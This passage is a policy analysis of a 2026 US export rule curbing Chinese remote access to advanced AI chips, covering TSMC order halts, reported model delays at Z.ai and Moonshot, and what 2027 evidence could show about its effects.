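A separate part of the rule requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS chose these countries for their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the suppliers report the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says they must do so every month. The exemption doesn't cover the other part of the rule, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still can't give Chinese customers large amounts of compute without a licence.

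The list matches much of what outsiders know about where Chinese companies rent chips. Johor is in Malaysia, the White House alleged that Moonshot had used banned servers in Thailand, and the deal Moonshot dropped in November was for chips in Indonesia. The rule could push Chinese customers towards data centres in Europe or the Middle East, but the limit on remote access applies there too. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's prime minister has said that the country can help with US checks and won't allow anyone to get around the controls, and Malaysia planned to put its data centres on alert. If host governments help, BIS will find this rule easier to enforce than the rules against smuggling, because a large data centre is hard to hide.

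### Chinese chip designers and TSMC

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad. A factory often can't be sure what a customer will do with a chip, so BIS presumes that any advanced processor is meant for AI data centres and needs a licence. TSMC could previously overcome this presumption for some Chinese designs by checking their computing power and other technical characteristics. Since 19 November it has not been able to do this for the affected customers.

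Within a day, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to two unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28 and 40 nanometre processes, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, the technique that joins processor and memory closely. BIS's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no mainland Chinese company. BIS also cut back the fast track for chips finished by approved packaging companies. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

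It is unclear how much AI compute China loses this way. One source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The 16 nm threshold also covers many products unrelated to AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for phones, televisions and cars among those at risk.

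Huawei is less exposed because SMIC already makes its chips. Independent designers and internet companies that design their own processors have the most to lose. They can move to SMIC, which would give Chinese chipmaking more of the customers that Dohmen thinks it needs. But they would have to redesign their chips for SMIC's processes and compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and China's scarce HBM. This part of the rule will almost certainly change the direction of Chinese AI development. For a year or two, it could also reduce the total supply of Chinese AI chips, just when companies that used to rent abroad want more of them.

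### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported three delays at two leading Chinese developers, citing people familiar with the matter. Only one of the delays had already happened.

| Delay | Earlier date | Later date | Cause, according to the sources | Status on 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5, first delay | November 2026 | End of 2026 | Partly the blocks on distillation | Happened |
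| GLM-5.5, second delay | End of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 or later | The new rule | Forecast |
| Kimi K4 | About January 2027, at the usual interval | Mid-2027 or later | Complete loss of compute abroad | Forecast, if that happens |

GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.ai (Zhipu), is to have about 3 trillion parameters, slightly more than Kimi K3. It was due in November, but Z.ai had not finished training it by late that month. The rule took effect only on the 19th, so it can hardly explain why the model was so far from ready. Z.ai may have lost some rented capacity earlier. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on the rule before BIS issued it, and data centres may have become wary of Chinese customers. But the source Reuters quotes on the first delay attributed it to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

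OpenAI and Anthropic, not the government, put those safeguards in place. They did so to protect their own products, and would have had the same reason to do it without export controls on chips. If the blocks delay Z.ai by a month, both the actual date, T₁, and the date without export controls, T₀, are a month later, so the effect of the controls, T₁ − T₀, stays the same.

A company short of chips has more reason to depend on distillation and loses more when distillation stops working. With all the chips it wanted, Z.ai might have replaced the missing training data with more reinforcement learning of its own and lost less time. Some of the delay from the blocks could therefore be an indirect effect of the controls, but Reuters' sources said nothing that shows how much.

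Chinese developers can also distil other models when they lose access to one. Moonshot has started to distil models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If those models are nearly as useful, the blocks will delay Moonshot by little more than the time it takes to switch, at least until Google and Meta tighten their own safeguards.

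Moonshot's forecast of 12 months or more between major releases is conditional on losing its overseas computing power entirely. We can check whether it is plausible. If preparing a release takes a fixed amount of calculation, the interval is inversely proportional to compute:

new interval / old interval = old compute / new compute

An interval that doubles therefore implies that Moonshot would lose half its compute. The company had reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop K3, according to The Information, as Cornelißen recounts, so a half is believable. For Chinese companies as a group, losing all rented chips would leave about 64 per cent of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. If methods improve fourfold a year, they would need

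log(1 / 0.64) / log(4) ≈ 0.32 years

to make up the difference, or about four months. With the lower estimate of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, it is just under three. Both results assume that BIS grants no licences, that nobody evades the rule and that companies rent nothing below the threshold, so for the country as a whole they are probably too high. Individual companies that did most of their training abroad could lose much more time.

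A longer interval between releases also doesn't necessarily mean slower progress, because a company that releases one model a year instead of two may improve more with each release. Moonshot would fall six months behind if K4 came six months late and was no better than the model it would otherwise have released in January. If Moonshot kept improving the model during the delay, it would fall behind by less.

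### Who gains from talk of delays

Reuters' sources were anonymous, and their motives are unknown. Z.ai has shareholders, and a missed deadline is less embarrassing if the cause is a foreign government or a competitor's safeguards. Chinese companies also gain if warnings that the rule will hurt them help to win exemptions or government support at home. OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, would like people to think their safeguards work.

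American officials also have an interest in the rule's success. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said on the day BIS issued it that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The Information had reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. BIS kept some distance from the rule, describing it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

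The delays may still be real. GLM-5.5 had not come out by 26 November, but only Reuters' unnamed sources say that Z.ai had planned to release it that month. The other two delays are predictions by people who may have something to gain. At that point the rule had been in force for a week, and existing data centres did not yet have to comply with it.

### GLM-5.4 and the case for domestic chips

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released a different model, GLM-5.4. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, Z.ai got the performance it wanted from a model of GLM-5.5's size with about a quarter of the parameters.

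The savings would matter most in inference. At 4 bits each, 750 billion parameters take up 375 gigabytes, which fits comfortably in one server with eight H20s. A 3-trillion-parameter model like Kimi K3 is too big even for eight H200s. Z.ai could serve a model like GLM-5.4 to its customers on chips that Chinese companies already own, or on Huawei's chips.

GLM-5.4 is weak evidence about the rule, though. Z.ai must have designed and trained it before 19 November, so it can't be a response. It may just have been ready when the flagship was not. Z.ai made the comparison with larger models itself, and models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters differ a good deal in quality. Even if the claim is right, Z.ai could have used the same design in a bigger model with more compute, as DeepSeek could have with the methods behind V3. GLM-5.4 shows that a Chinese developer can still release competitive models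 while its largest one is delayed, but we can't infer from it when GLM-5.5 would have come out with unrestricted chips.

Many observers expect Chinese chipmakers to benefit. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said that the tighter restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more incentive to speed up work on its own chips. That incentive doesn't immediately replace the lost chips. A company that loses 10,000 rented Nvidia chips in February can't train on Ascend chips that Huawei has not yet made, and the supply of HBM will limit Huawei's output in 2027 whatever the demand. The incentive may still matter by the end of the decade.

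Beijing can also make the effect larger or smaller. China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). Beijing could instead let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. These would replace more than half of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad if there really are 600,000, but less than a tenth if there are closer to 80,000, as Nvidia's accounts suggest.

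### What 2027 could show

The rule gives researchers a better test than most earlier measures because companies can't stockpile rented time the way they stockpiled chips. It also affects some Chinese developers much more than others.

| Evidence in 2027 | If the rule slows pace | If it changes only direction |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Chinese models reach given scores later than the earlier trend predicts, and the companies that rented most fall furthest behind | Scores stay on trend, but developers build smaller models or train them on Chinese chips |
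| Prices | Nvidia chips become dearer to use in China and cheaper abroad, and the difference lasts | The difference appears, then shrinks as companies find substitutes |
| Chip orders | Orders for Chinese chips exceed deliveries, and buyers use what they get mainly for inference | Deliveries replace the lost capacity, and companies complete large training runs on Chinese chips |

Extrapolating from the trend up to Kimi K3, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027. A match around that date would suggest that the rule had little immediate effect on pace. A much later match would be consistent with a slowdown, but would not show whether it came from reduced access to chips or from American safeguards against distillation. Researchers could distinguish these causes by comparing companies that rented heavily abroad with companies that mostly used chips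 at home, since the safeguards affect both groups. Models released before the spring will provide little evidence, because developers will have done most of the training before the February deadline.

The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Data centres in Asia were also sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. Both are what we would expect if Chinese customers were leaving, but one small fall in price proves little, and rents also tend to drop when newer chips appear. Prices inside China will be more informative, especially any rise above the roughly 6 million yuan that an eight-chip H200 server already cost there in October. If prices move neither in China nor abroad, the most likely explanation is that licences or evasion have kept the rented chips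 available, in which case the rule will not have tested the effect of losing them.

American developers can also rent the capacity that Chinese companies give up, which may help them release better models sooner. That would lengthen the capability lag without delaying any Chinese model, so researchers also need to look at when Chinese models reach a fixed score.

Chip orders are the easiest evidence to misread. A jump in Huawei's orders would show that companies want replacements, but Chinese officials would probably cite it as progress towards self-reliance and American officials as a sign of shortage. Chip deliveries and use are better evidence. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that the supply of AI chips had kept its spending below forecast, and similar statements from Tencent or Alibaba in 2027 would help show whether money or hardware was the limit. The clearest sign that the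 rule had changed the direction of Chinese AI development without slowing it would be a model such as GLM-5.5 or Kimi K4 that arrived on schedule, matched the scores expected of it, and was verifiably put through its main training on Chinese chips.
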